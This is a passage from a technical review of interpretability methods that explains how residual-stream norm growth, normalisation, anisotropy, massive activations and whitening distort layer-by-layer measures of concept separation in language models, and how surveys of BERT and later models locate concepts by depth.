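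The stream's length also differs between models. Kumar and colleagues found it 4.8 to 20.1 times longer in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama at matched depths, so a raw difference norm of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing which model it came from. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) point out that the length stays bounded, instead of growing across layers, in BERT and other models that normalise the stream itself after each addition.

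### Why later blocks write larger vectors

Some of the growth in activation size comes simply from adding vectors. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) consider layers that each add an independent random vector of length 1. Independent vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ layers, which is 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64. Adding another vector of length 1 would turn the residual stream by about 14 degrees after 16 layers and 7 degrees after 64. To overwrite the existing sum, the next layer would have to add a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$.

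This creates a feedback loop in which larger writes lengthen the stream, so later writes have to be larger still. If every layer writes a vector at right angles to the stream and 30% as long, the stream grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2} \approx 1.044$ per layer, close to the rate in GPT-2 XL. With constant-size writes, the stream would grow much more slowly, at a rate that falls with depth.

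It is less clear how models produce the larger writes. Training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights and so discourages models from using them to enlarge the writes. Franke and colleagues think the likely source is the learned gain in the normalisation at the start of each block, because a larger gain enlarges the block's input and so its output. Training code often exempts these gains from weight decay. In GPT-2 XL, however, the attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, so the gains may not be the whole explanation.

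Growth may also let a model discard old information. Each block receives only the normalised stream, which doesn't directly show how long a vector must be to cancel something already there. Writing new information at a larger size makes the old information relatively small without cancelling it. This is plausible, but models do seem to erase information too. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's update in Llama 3.1 70B and the stream it is added to. After a brief early phase of strengthening, most layers in the first half wrote vectors that pointed partly against the stream. The sign changed near the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already there.

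Layer writes in Llama 3.1 70B also do not grow in full proportion to the residual stream. Their size relative to the stream stays roughly steady in the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, and recovers only in the last few layers. The stream can still grow because writes that point along it lengthen it more than writes of the same size in other directions. A write 10% as long as the stream adds 10% to its length if aligned with it, but only 0.5% if at right angles to it. Part of a large difference in late layers may therefore be a difference from earlier layers that later writes have lengthened.

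Transformers can work without the norm of the residual stream growing across layers. Franke and colleagues compared a standard 0.5-billion-parameter model with nGPT, an earlier design that resets the stream to a fixed length after each addition. The norm grew with depth in the standard model but not in nGPT. The researchers' own design, which normalises approximately, prevented most of the growth and converged up to 40% faster in training than a standard design. A rising raw norm is therefore partly a consequence of the architecture, regardless of the concept being measured.

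### A peak at the end without late processing

Suppose the norm of a model's residual stream grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer over 48 layers, and the mean difference for some concept is always 5% of that norm. The norm of the raw difference then grows by a factor of $1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$ and peaks at the last layer, even though its size relative to the stream never changes.

The raw norm can also hide a real peak. If the difference's share of the stream rises until layer 24 and then falls by 2% per layer, it is down to 62% of its maximum by layer 48. But because the stream's norm grows by 4.5% per layer, the difference's raw norm still changes by a factor of $1.045 \times 0.98 \approx 1.024$ per layer. It therefore rises by another 77% after layer 24 and peaks at layer 48, 24 layers too late.

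The raw norm decreases only if the share falls by more than $1 - 1/g$ per layer, where $g$ is the growth factor. This threshold is 4.3% in this example, 8.7% at the average rate for Llama 3.1 8B, and about 25% at the rate Dhor and Chen report for Qwen3-8B, though that rate may hold over only a few layers. A concept that fades more slowly than the threshold will appear to strengthen at every layer.

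### Taking the scale out

The simplest correction is to divide the raw difference norm by the mean activation norm at the same layer. In the example above, this recovers the share and puts the peak back at layer 24. It doesn't change the direction of the mean-difference vector, because the divisor is the same for every text at a layer.

Dividing by a single number per layer works well only if activations have similar lengths across texts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much these lengths vary at the last prompt token, three quarters of the way through the layers of seven models. In six Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of the length was 6 to 9% of its mean. In Gemma-2-9B it was 53%, which they attribute to that model's extra normalisation of block outputs. Across all prompt tokens, the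 standard deviation ranged from about 100% to 479% of the mean, largely because of the first token. The mean length should therefore be computed at the same token position as the mean-difference vector.

The mean length also includes any component that all the texts share. If a layer adds the same long vector to every activation and the stream doubles in length, the ratio halves, although the two classes are just as easy to tell apart. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to separability, but it is still informative about size, since the next block receives a difference that is smaller relative to the whole activation.

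Another option is to pass each activation through the model's own normalisation before averaging, which gives the difference as the next block receives it. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes LayerNorm geometrically. LayerNorm removes the part of the vector along the direction whose coordinates are all equal, rescales the rest to length $\sqrt{d}$ for a vector of $d$ coordinates, and then applies the learned gain and shift. RMSNorm omits the first step. In seven models run on a million Wikipedia tokens, normalisation reduced the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths by a factor of 10 to 100.

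This remedy is limited because the learned gains differ between layers, and between the attention and feed-forward blocks of one layer. A normalised difference of length 3 at layer 5 is therefore still not in the same units as one at layer 25. If Franke and colleagues are right that the gains drive the growth, applying them may also put some of the growth back into the profile. Leaving them out avoids this, but the result is no longer exactly what the block receives. Normalising each text separately also means that the differences written by successive layers no longer add up to the total.

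Scaling every activation to unit length is the same as RMSNorm without its gain, apart from the constant $\sqrt{d}$. All layers then share a fixed scale, on which two class averages can be at most 2 apart. However, scaling also makes each coordinate depend on the others. For example, if the first coordinate represents the concept, two texts with activations (3, 4) and (3, 0) have the same concept value. At unit length, the activations become (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), which differ in the first coordinate only because the originals differed in the second. If one class of texts consistently contains more of something unrelated, scaling creates a concept difference between the classes that is absent from the raw activations.

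The separation S(l) cancels any factor that multiplies all activations at a layer, but differences in activation length between texts still add to the spread in its denominator. This spread is at least as large as the standard deviation of the lengths, so on texts like those that Aparin and Gaintseva used, it would be at least half the mean length in Gemma-2-9B. In the Llama and Qwen models, this minimum is below a tenth of the mean length. Computing S(l) on unit-length activations removes the length differences, but not the uneven variance between directions or the upward bias from small samples.

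### Whether length matters to a probe

Norm growth affects linear probes much less, because researchers train a new probe at each layer and its weights can adjust to that layer's scale. Only differences in activation norm between texts or tokens at the same layer could matter, and two studies tested these directly.

Aparin and Gaintseva trained three kinds of probe at each layer of seven models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The first used the raw activations, the second used the activations scaled to unit length, and the third used only their length. The labels came from four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. The raw and unit-length probes had nearly the same accuracy at each layer, while the length-only probes stayed close to chance. This was also true of Gemma, whose activation lengths vary widely. Discarding length therefore loses almost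 no accuracy, at least for these concepts.

Vigneaux and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison on GPT-2 small with a structural probe. The probe learns a linear map under which the squared distance between two words approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Its score is the share of the tree's links that it recovers. The best score was 0.7755 on unnormalised states and 0.7741 on the same states after LayerNorm, where it occurred one measurement point earlier.

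Vigneaux and colleagues explain why normalising could change the score so little. The probe works on differences between words, so the shift in LayerNorm cancels, and its linear map can absorb both the gain and the subtraction of each token's mean coordinate. No fixed linear map can reproduce the remaining step, which divides each token by its size. Normalising lowered the score by 0.005 on average across all the points they measured. The change exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the vectors in the residual stream lengthen sharply. They trained one probe per point, without repeats, so the gap of 0.0014 between the two peaks is probably noise, and the difference in the peaks' positions may be too.

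Kumar and colleagues looked for shapes such as helices in the activations for numbers, and tested whether each shape belonged to the concept itself or came from a related quantity. As a control, they also ran the test on activations scaled to unit length. The shape belonged to the concept in 18% of cases with unaltered activations and in 19% with unit-length activations.

Length matters more when an experimenter changes the activations. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations towards a concept direction until the cosine between them was 0.7. Making the rotated vectors 20% longer, rather than keeping their original length, improved the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8. The steering effect changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for other information. But in a pre-normalised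 model, the next block receives the same input at either length, so the benefit more likely arises because later blocks' additions change the direction of a longer residual stream less.

Norm growth can thus move the peak of a raw difference norm by dozens of layers while barely moving the peak in probe accuracy. A raw difference norm that peaks in the top layers is weak evidence about the concept until the researcher corrects for scale. A late peak in held-out accuracy needs a different explanation, unless the probe has a fixed penalty on its weights, which makes it sensitive to scale. Profiles that plot a probe's unnormalised score are also sensitive to scale.

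### Which layer is layer 7?

A numbering error can place even a correctly measured peak at the wrong layer. A 12-layer model has 13 states at layer boundaries, counting the embedding that enters the first layer. Csordás and colleagues call the embedding $h_0$, so the output of the seventh layer is $h_7$. *Geometric Evolution Maps* numbers only the layer outputs, starting from 0, so it calls the same state layer 6. Vigneaux and colleagues count the embedding before and after adding position information, and then the state after every attention and feed-forward block. In their numbering of GPT-2 small, the output of the seventh layer is point 15. Their unnormalised score peaked at point 16, which is halfway through the eighth layer.

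An error of one layer hardly matters for detecting a concept, but it changes which blocks appear to compute it and can cause a steering vector to be added at the wrong layer. If a library returns the embedding as state 0 but also numbers its layers from 0, state 7 is the output of layer 6. A researcher who computes a vector from state 7 and adds it to the output of layer 7 has applied it one layer late. Including the embedding also makes S(l) undefined there for the final "is" of the film-review template, because the difference and the spread are both zero at the embedding.

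The other common error concerns the last hidden state. For GPT-2 and Llama models, Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library returns a list of hidden states in which only the last entry has gone through the final normalisation before the unembedding.

A raw profile built from this list ends in a jump or drop caused by the final RMSNorm rather than by the last layer. RMSNorm scales every 4,096-dimensional vector to a length of 64 before it applies the gains. If vectors in the residual stream had length 300, this scaling shrinks the final difference to about a fifth of its size, and a curve that was still rising appears to peak one layer before the end. The logit lens also gives wrong results if it normalises the final state again, because it then applies the gains twice.

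One can check whether the library has already normalised the last state by multiplying that state by the unembedding without further normalisation. If the result matches the model's output scores, the state was already normalised. Recording the last layer's output directly during the run gives the unnormalised vector, which is the one to compare with the earlier layers.

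## Measurements of uneven variance and very large coordinates

Dividing by the typical length of activations puts layers on a common scale, but it rescales every direction within a layer by the same factor. Activations share a large common component, and they vary much more along some directions than along others. The literature often calls both properties anisotropy, although they affect a layer profile differently.

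### A shared offset and uneven variance

Early studies measured the angles between vectors. Ethayarajh (2019) compared the vectors for randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (an older recurrent network) and found average cosine similarities approaching 1 in upper layers. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that a few "rogue dimensions" dominated such similarities. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured a mean cosine similarity of 0.997 between random vectors from GPT-2's last layer.

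Suppose each activation is the sum of an offset common to all texts and a part that varies. If the varying parts point in unrelated directions, the mean cosine is roughly the offset's share of the squared length. With a mean of 0.997, the varying part accounts for 0.3% of the squared length, so it is about 5% as long as the whole activation. The mean cosine therefore measures the relative size of the offset and provides little information about how evenly the varying part spreads over directions.

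The offset cancels in a mean difference because both averages contain it, but it pushes the cosine between the two class means towards 1. If the class means are (100, 5) and (100, −5), their cosine is 0.995. If the next layer removes most of the offset and leaves (10, 5) and (10, −5), the cosine drops to 0.6. A plot of the cosine by layer would show the classes separating sharply at that layer, even though the mean difference is (0, 10) both before and after it.

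Offsets do change this abruptly in some models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that the mean cosine between random activations exceeded 0.85 at mid-depth in every model it tested, across five model families. In BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the cosine rose quickly from the input, stayed high, and fell sharply in the final two layers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared last-token activations from different prompts and found almost no change with depth, with cosines of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. However, it left out the last layer, where part of any drop would occur. The two papers also used different models and token positions, so neither result can be relied on to predict the offset in another experiment.

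Uneven variance does not cancel. One measure of it is the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. It equals the number of coordinates if the variances are all equal, and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports this ratio for ten models with 2,880 to 8,192 coordinates, after removing each activation's component along the unembedding direction of the predicted token. The average was about 4 for 224 prompts that reworded 14 short questions, and about 22 for varied story openings.

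Contrast sets built from templates probably resemble the reworded questions. When variance has a participation ratio of $r$, the squared norm of a chance difference varies between samples of texts by a fraction of about $\sqrt{2/r}$. This is 30% for a ratio of 22 and 71% for a ratio of 4, compared with 4 or 5% when 1,000 directions share the variance. Guda's ratios include variation between questions as well as within them, so they are only a rough guide to the spread within a class.

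### Where very large coordinates come from

Massive activations are an extreme form of anisotropy. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that Sun, Chen, Kolter and Liu described them in 2024 as a few coordinates with nearly constant, extreme values, mostly at the first token or at delimiters. The values act as a built-in bias for attention and do not form in models that have an explicit learned bias. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and occur in GPT-2 at coordinates 138, 378 and 447.

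Very large coordinates appear and disappear at particular depths. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them to one or two early blocks in Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen3 8B, the feed-forward block of layer 7 writes them, and the feed-forward blocks of layers 35 and 36 write nearly opposite values that cancel them. The blocks in between add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the same coordinates.

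A feed-forward block in these models multiplies two linear functions of its input. For the affected coordinates, the two functions are nearly the same, so the output grows with the square of the input's alignment with one particular direction. For the few tokens that align with it, all the affected coordinates increase sharply together. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the normalisation before this block also contributes in Qwen3-4B, because its learned gains give more weight to coordinates that are already prominent in the first token.

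This does not explain why the large values fall on single coordinates, since the stream could be rotated to spread them over all the coordinates without changing the model's output. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. Replacing LayerNorm with a version unaffected by rotation did not remove these outliers. The researchers then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks. The outliers disappeared from the stream's coordinates but remained in those that the blocks used. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute the outliers to the Adam optimiser, which scales the update to each weight separately.

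In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured the length of the first token's vector in two models that put a fixed start token before every text.

| State | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Output of layer 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Output of layer 5 | 594 | 265 |
| Output of layer 20 | 595 | 269 |
| Output of the last layer | 248 | 326 |

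In the middle layers, the first token's vector was about 14 times as long as the vectors at other positions. This is compatible with individual coordinates being many hundreds of times their usual size. In Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary vector would have a length of about 42, so each of its 3,072 coordinates would be about 0.8 if all were equal in size. A coordinate of 594 is nearly 800 times as large.

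The last row is harder to interpret. Late cancellation should shorten the vector. Llama's vector does get shorter, but Mistral's gets longer. Mistral may handle these values differently. The last measurement may also include the final normalisation, in which case neither change would show what the last layer did.

### Why S(l) can rank two concepts the wrong way round

Suppose activations have 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates. Within each class, 999 of them have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 100. The total variance is $999 + 10{,}000 = 10{,}999$, and its square root, the denominator of S(l), is about 105. One concept shifts an ordinary coordinate by 5, and another shifts the large coordinate by 50.

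| | Shift of 5, ordinary coordinate | Shift of 50, large coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference norm | 5 | 50 |
| Separation S | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of a midpoint threshold | 99% | 60% |

The accuracies assume normally distributed activations and classes of equal size. S is ten times as large for the second concept as for the first, although the first is almost perfectly readable and the second is barely readable. This is because the large coordinate supplies 91% of the total variance, so S measures every difference relative to the noise in that coordinate, even when the difference lies in another one.

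Sampling makes this worse, because with 250 texts per class the sampling floor of about 0.09 is higher than the true S for the readable concept. The mean-difference vector is also a poor detector, because its chance error on the large coordinate is typically about 9, while the real difference on the ordinary coordinate is 5. A classifier that projects new texts onto this vector therefore depends mostly on the large coordinate and is typically about 51% accurate.

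A coordinate that is large at only some depths can create or hide a peak. If the coordinate in the example had a standard deviation of 1 outside layers 7 to 35, the first concept would have an S of 0.16 outside that range and 0.05 within it. The profile would dip sharply in the middle of the model, even though accuracy was 99% at every layer.

Linear probes avoid the problem only partly. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual penalty on squared weights favours directions with high variance. If $v_j$ is a probe's weight on direction $j$ after rescaling that direction to unit variance, the penalty is proportional to $\sum_j v_j^2/\lambda_j$. In the example, the penalty for relying on an ordinary coordinate is 10,000 times the penalty for relying equally on the large one. If the large coordinate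 reflects text length, and length correlates with the concept, a penalised probe may use length even though a better signal is available.

### When constant activations cancel

A reasonable reply is that S(l) depends on variance, and a coordinate can be very large without varying. Guda argues that massive activations stay roughly constant across inputs and so contribute little variance, even if they dominate the norm. Guda takes this claim from the 2024 work on massive activations and does not test it.

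If every text begins with the same start token, the mean difference at the first position is zero. That token can attend only to itself, so its activations are the same whatever text follows. Ruscio and colleagues found a standard deviation of zero at this position in every layer they measured, over eight prompts.

The reply can fail if the researcher averages over all positions and the classes differ in text length. In Llama-3.2-3B, a first-token vector with a norm of 594 contributes 29.7 to the average over a 20-token text and 23.8 over a 25-token text. If all the texts in one class have 20 tokens and all those in the other have 25, the mean difference contains a vector with a norm of 5.9, a seventh of an ordinary activation's norm, that reflects only text length. This vector would appear and disappear with the massive activations, so it would look like a concept that the middle layers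 handle. Leaving the first position out of the average removes this artifact.

Delimiters can cause a larger error. If only one class of texts ends in a full stop, and the model has massive activations on full stops, the mean difference at the last token may consist almost entirely of those activations.

Unmatched first words are a risk in models without a start token, such as Qwen. Ruscio and colleagues varied the first token of otherwise identical prompts in Qwen-2.5-3B and examined attention heads that attend heavily to it. In two heads at layer 5, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of the output at position 64. Different opening words can therefore affect activations much later in the text. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B had nearly the same direction and length for inputs from different tasks.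 The two findings are compatible, because a 1% change in a vector of length 600 is still a difference of 6. Matching the first words, or adding the same opening to every text, removes the need to decide how much this matters.

Even when massive activations cancel, the argument does not cover coordinates that vary and are large but not massive. The participation ratios show that a few directions can hold most of the variance at the last token, where massive activations are usually absent.

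### Centring, dropping and standardising

Centring subtracts a mean from every activation. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) does this before computing cosines, following Mu and Viswanath (2018), who also removed the top principal components. Centring removes the shared offset from cosines but changes neither the mean difference nor S(l). If the two classes are the same size, subtracting their joint mean makes the class means exact opposites, so their cosine is −1 at every layer. Subtracting a mean computed from other texts, at the same layer and token position, avoids this.

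Dropping the large coordinate from the example raises the first concept's S to 0.16 but removes the second concept completely. Coordinates that look like a nuisance may also matter for the model's performance. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) masked single coordinates in a model with 2,304 of them. On average over 57 exam subjects, 12 of these masks lowered accuracy by at least 4%, and the worst lowered it by 14.6%. The coordinates that mattered most were not necessarily the largest, so this result is a reason for caution but not evidence against dropping any particular coordinate.

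Changing a coordinate during a run is riskier than dropping it from recorded activations, because it affects the model's computation. When *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* held three massive coordinates fixed at every layer, attention to the start token fell from 0.675 to 0.049.

Dropping coordinates also relies on the large direction lining up with a coordinate, and the rotation experiment shows that it need not. Removing the top principal components works in any orientation. Ono and colleagues object that this discards information and requires choosing how many components to remove, a number that differs between models. With tightly matched texts, it may also remove the concept itself, because the concept may be the main way the texts vary.

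Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example this gives differences of 5 and 0.5, which are in the right order, and it needs only one variance per coordinate. Holstege and colleagues point out that standardising leaves correlations in place. If two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, differences of (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2) have the same standardised length, 0.28. Accuracy is 54% for the first, which lies along the direction in which the coordinates vary together, and 92% for the second, which lies across that direction, where there is very little noise.

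### Whitening from too few examples

Whitening accounts for correlations by multiplying activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. The length of a mean difference is then the Mahalanobis distance between the classes. In the 1,000-coordinate example the distances are 5 and 0.5, and in the correlated example they are 0.2 and 2.8.

Whitening can change results substantially. Ono and colleagues whitened the vectors used in a standard test of social bias, which compares cosines between groups of words. Over 30% of 70 combinations of model and test gained or lost statistical significance, and effects grew in some cases and shrank in others. They also centred the vectors, so either step may have contributed. They estimated the covariance from 100,000 vectors per model, about 130 for each of the 768 coordinates in their transformers.

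Most studies of concepts have far fewer texts. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, examined why training on reasoning problems can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. They computed a safety direction (refusals minus compliant answers) and a reasoning direction (correct minus incorrect solutions) at each layer of two Qwen2.5 models. To compare the two directions, they took last-token activations from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, computed the covariance at each layer, and added a small ridge term to make it invertible:

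$$\Sigma_{\text{reg}} = \Sigma_l + 10^{-3} I, \qquad \cos_w(R,S) = \frac{R^\top \Sigma_{\text{reg}}^{-1} S}{\sqrt{(R^\top \Sigma_{\text{reg}}^{-1} R)(S^\top \Sigma_{\text{reg}}^{-1} S)}}.$$

In the 3B model, this whitened cosine was 0.47 at layer 0 and negative from layer 10 on. In the 7B model, it reached −0.75 near the top layer.

The 600 centred activations span at most 599 directions. The smaller model has 2,048 coordinates and the larger 3,584, so at least 1,449 and 2,985 directions, respectively, have no measured variance. The ridge term assigns each of these a variance of 0.001, or a standard deviation of about 0.03. A difference of length 1 then counts as 32 in an unmeasured direction, but as 1 in a direction with a measured variance of 1. If the safety and reasoning directions, which come from other texts, lie partly in the unmeasured directions, the ridge term may largely determine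 the cosine. Zhu and colleagues report a condition number (the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest) below 400,000 at every layer, so the inverse is numerically stable, but the covariance may still be inaccurate.

A ridge term of fixed size also reintroduces the effect of norm growth. If activations double in size from one layer to the next, a difference in a measured direction keeps its whitened length, because the standard deviation doubles too. The assumed standard deviation in an unmeasured direction stays at 0.03, so the whitened length doubles. Scaling the ridge term with the average variance at each layer would prevent this.

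Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix that matches the average variance. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) uses it to stop poorly estimated directions from dominating a whitened mean difference. Holstege and colleagues use a later version that adjusts the variance along each principal direction separately. In their simulations, whitening without shrinkage was especially harmful when the number of examples was close to the number of coordinates, because it greatly inflated some pure-noise directions. Adding texts can therefore worsen the results of unshrunk whitening as the number of texts approaches the number of coordinates, before further texts improve them.

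Another solution is to use a larger sample of ordinary text, which is easy to collect because every token position supplies an activation. But the resulting covariance describes general text, and two classes of film reviews may vary in quite different directions. Pooling the two classes without first subtracting each class's mean creates a different problem, because the covariance then includes the difference being measured. If the classes are of equal size, the whitened length cannot exceed 2. True distances of 5 and 10 become 1.86 and 1.96, which flattens the top of a profile without moving its peak.

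### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), take the scale from the model's output instead of from the spread of activations. Their causal inner product is meant to make concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, orthogonal. Between unembedding vectors, it uses the inverse covariance of those vectors over the vocabulary. The matching squared length for a difference between activations is

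$$\Delta^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\, \Delta,$$

where $\gamma$ is the unembedding vector of a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. This is the variance, over tokens, of the change in score that $\Delta$ causes. A difference that raises every token's score by 2 has a length of zero, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. One that raises some scores and lowers others has a positive length.

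The researcher can compute the covariance over the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3, so sampling is not a problem. The length also stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates that leaves the scores unchanged, so it avoids the arbitrariness that Cain demonstrated.

It is less suitable for comparing layers. The same matrix applies at every depth, so norm growth remains unless the researcher normalises the activations. Using it below the last layer also requires the same assumption as the logit lens. If later blocks will use a distinction that does not yet affect any token's score, its length is near zero, even if a probe detects it perfectly. For a concept that influences the next word, the length will therefore tend to peak in the later layers.

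## Surveys of separation curves across many models

Dividing the separation by a suitable scale makes layers comparable, but a peak can be treated as a concept's location only if it stays at about the same layer when the texts, the model or the rule for reading the curve changes. Several surveys have repeated one measurement across many tasks, concepts and models, and they show how often the peak stays in place.

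### An ordered sequence in BERT

Older language software worked as a pipeline that labelled each word's part of speech, then parsed the grammar, then worked out semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They trained probes for eight labelling tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT and kept BERT's weights fixed. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it labelled, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

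They did not pick a best layer for each task. Their probe received a weighted sum of all the layers and learned the weights during training. If $s_\ell$ is the weight on layer $\ell$, and the weights are positive and sum to one, the task's centre of gravity is

$$\bar{\ell} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{24} \ell\, s_\ell .$$

The centre of gravity is an average, so weights of one half on layers 4 and 20 put it at layer 12, which the probe does not use. The vectors in BERT's layers have similar lengths, but the weights would be harder to compare in a pre-normalised model, because a small weight on a long vector can contribute as much as a large weight on a short one.

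Their second measure adds layers one at a time. A probe with access to layers 0 to $\ell$ reaches some F1 score, and $\delta_\ell$ is its improvement over the probe that stops one layer earlier. The "expected layer" averages the layer numbers, weighted by these improvements:

$$\bar{\ell}_{\delta} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \ell\,\delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \delta_\ell}.$$

Tenney and colleagues found the tasks in the traditional order on both measures, with parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network. However, the two measures placed the tasks at different depths. For many tasks, the largest score gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the largest weights were in layers 9 to 20.

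The order also held only on average. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probe favoured labelling "Toronto" as a place in the lower layers. It switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic-role probe had identified Toronto as the thing the player smoked.

### Whether the order reflects depth

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested the claim statistically. The expected layer correlated strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). With eight tasks, the second result is compatible with no relationship.

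They also doubted that the expected layer measures depth. For every task, the single largest improvement came in the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came in layer 1. If 60% of a task's total improvement comes at layer 1 and the rest is spread evenly over layers 2 to 24, its expected layer is 5.8, although there is no unusual improvement near layer 6. A task with a longer tail of small improvements gets a higher expected layer even if its peak is at the same layer. In line with this, the pipeline order correlated almost as strongly with how evenly a task's improvements were spread (r = −0.869 for a measure of unevenness).

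Niu and colleagues therefore called the pipeline claim inconclusive. They thought the data equally consistent with grammar and meaning running in parallel through all the layers, with meaning spread more evenly. They also object to averaging layer numbers, because these are only ranks. That seems too strict, since each layer is a step of processing, but an average still poorly describes the location of something spread over the whole network.

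Jawahar and colleagues had earlier probed each layer of the 12-layer BERT on ten tasks. Niu and colleagues computed Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between each task's best layer and its type (surface, grammatical or semantic). It was 0.596 over all ten tasks but 0.269 without the surface tasks, such as predicting sentence length. For some tasks, the best layer was barely better than other layers. For the tense of the main verb, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differed by only about 0.3 percentage points.

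The results also depend on the random seed. Niu and colleagues trained a probe that could weight the layers differently for each sentence, using 20 seeds. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the standard deviation of the top-weighted layer across sentences was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another.

Even a stable difference between two tasks may have another cause, such as context length, the number of tokens from the start of the first relevant word or phrase to the end of the last. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) computed expected layers for seven tasks in the 12-layer BERT, separately for examples of different context lengths. For four of the tasks, including coreference and semantic roles, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

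Grammatical links had a lower expected layer than named entities, such as people and places, in every range of lengths. But the order reversed when the links all spanned at least nine tokens and the named entities spanned three to five, so comparing them without matching lengths can mislead. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference present in every subgroup reverses in the totals because they weight the subgroups differently.

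Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks for BERT by choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task. About 96% of the 5,040 possible rankings could not be produced this way, so some differences between tasks hold for any choice of lengths. Still, a published ranking depends partly on the datasets. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend comparing tasks within the same range of lengths, which controls for length but not for other factors, such as word frequency.

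Later work on "concept depth" extended the idea of an order to larger generative models. In *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), Jin, Yu and colleagues trained probes across the layers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on factual, emotional and reasoning tasks. The probes tended to reach good accuracy in shallower layers for simpler tasks than for harder ones. The tasks came from different datasets, so the objection about context length applies here too.

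### Dividing a curve into zones

Henry measured separation curves for seven concepts in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, from eight families including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen. The concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 contrasting pairs of texts for each concept, and Henry computed S(l) at the last token after every layer. The account below follows the second version of the study, from August 2026, which withdrew or corrected much of the first.

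Henry divides each curve into "concept allocation zones". An algorithm finds local peaks and places a boundary at the lowest point between each pair of neighbours. A peak must rise above its surroundings by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and the algorithm merges two zones if the valley between them is shallower than 3% of it. Every layer belongs to some zone, since the first zone starts at the first layer and the last one ends at the last. Being inside a zone therefore says nothing about a layer. Henry instead gives each zone a score:

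$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar{S}} \times \left(1 + \frac{C}{\bar{C}}\right) \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{N}}.$$

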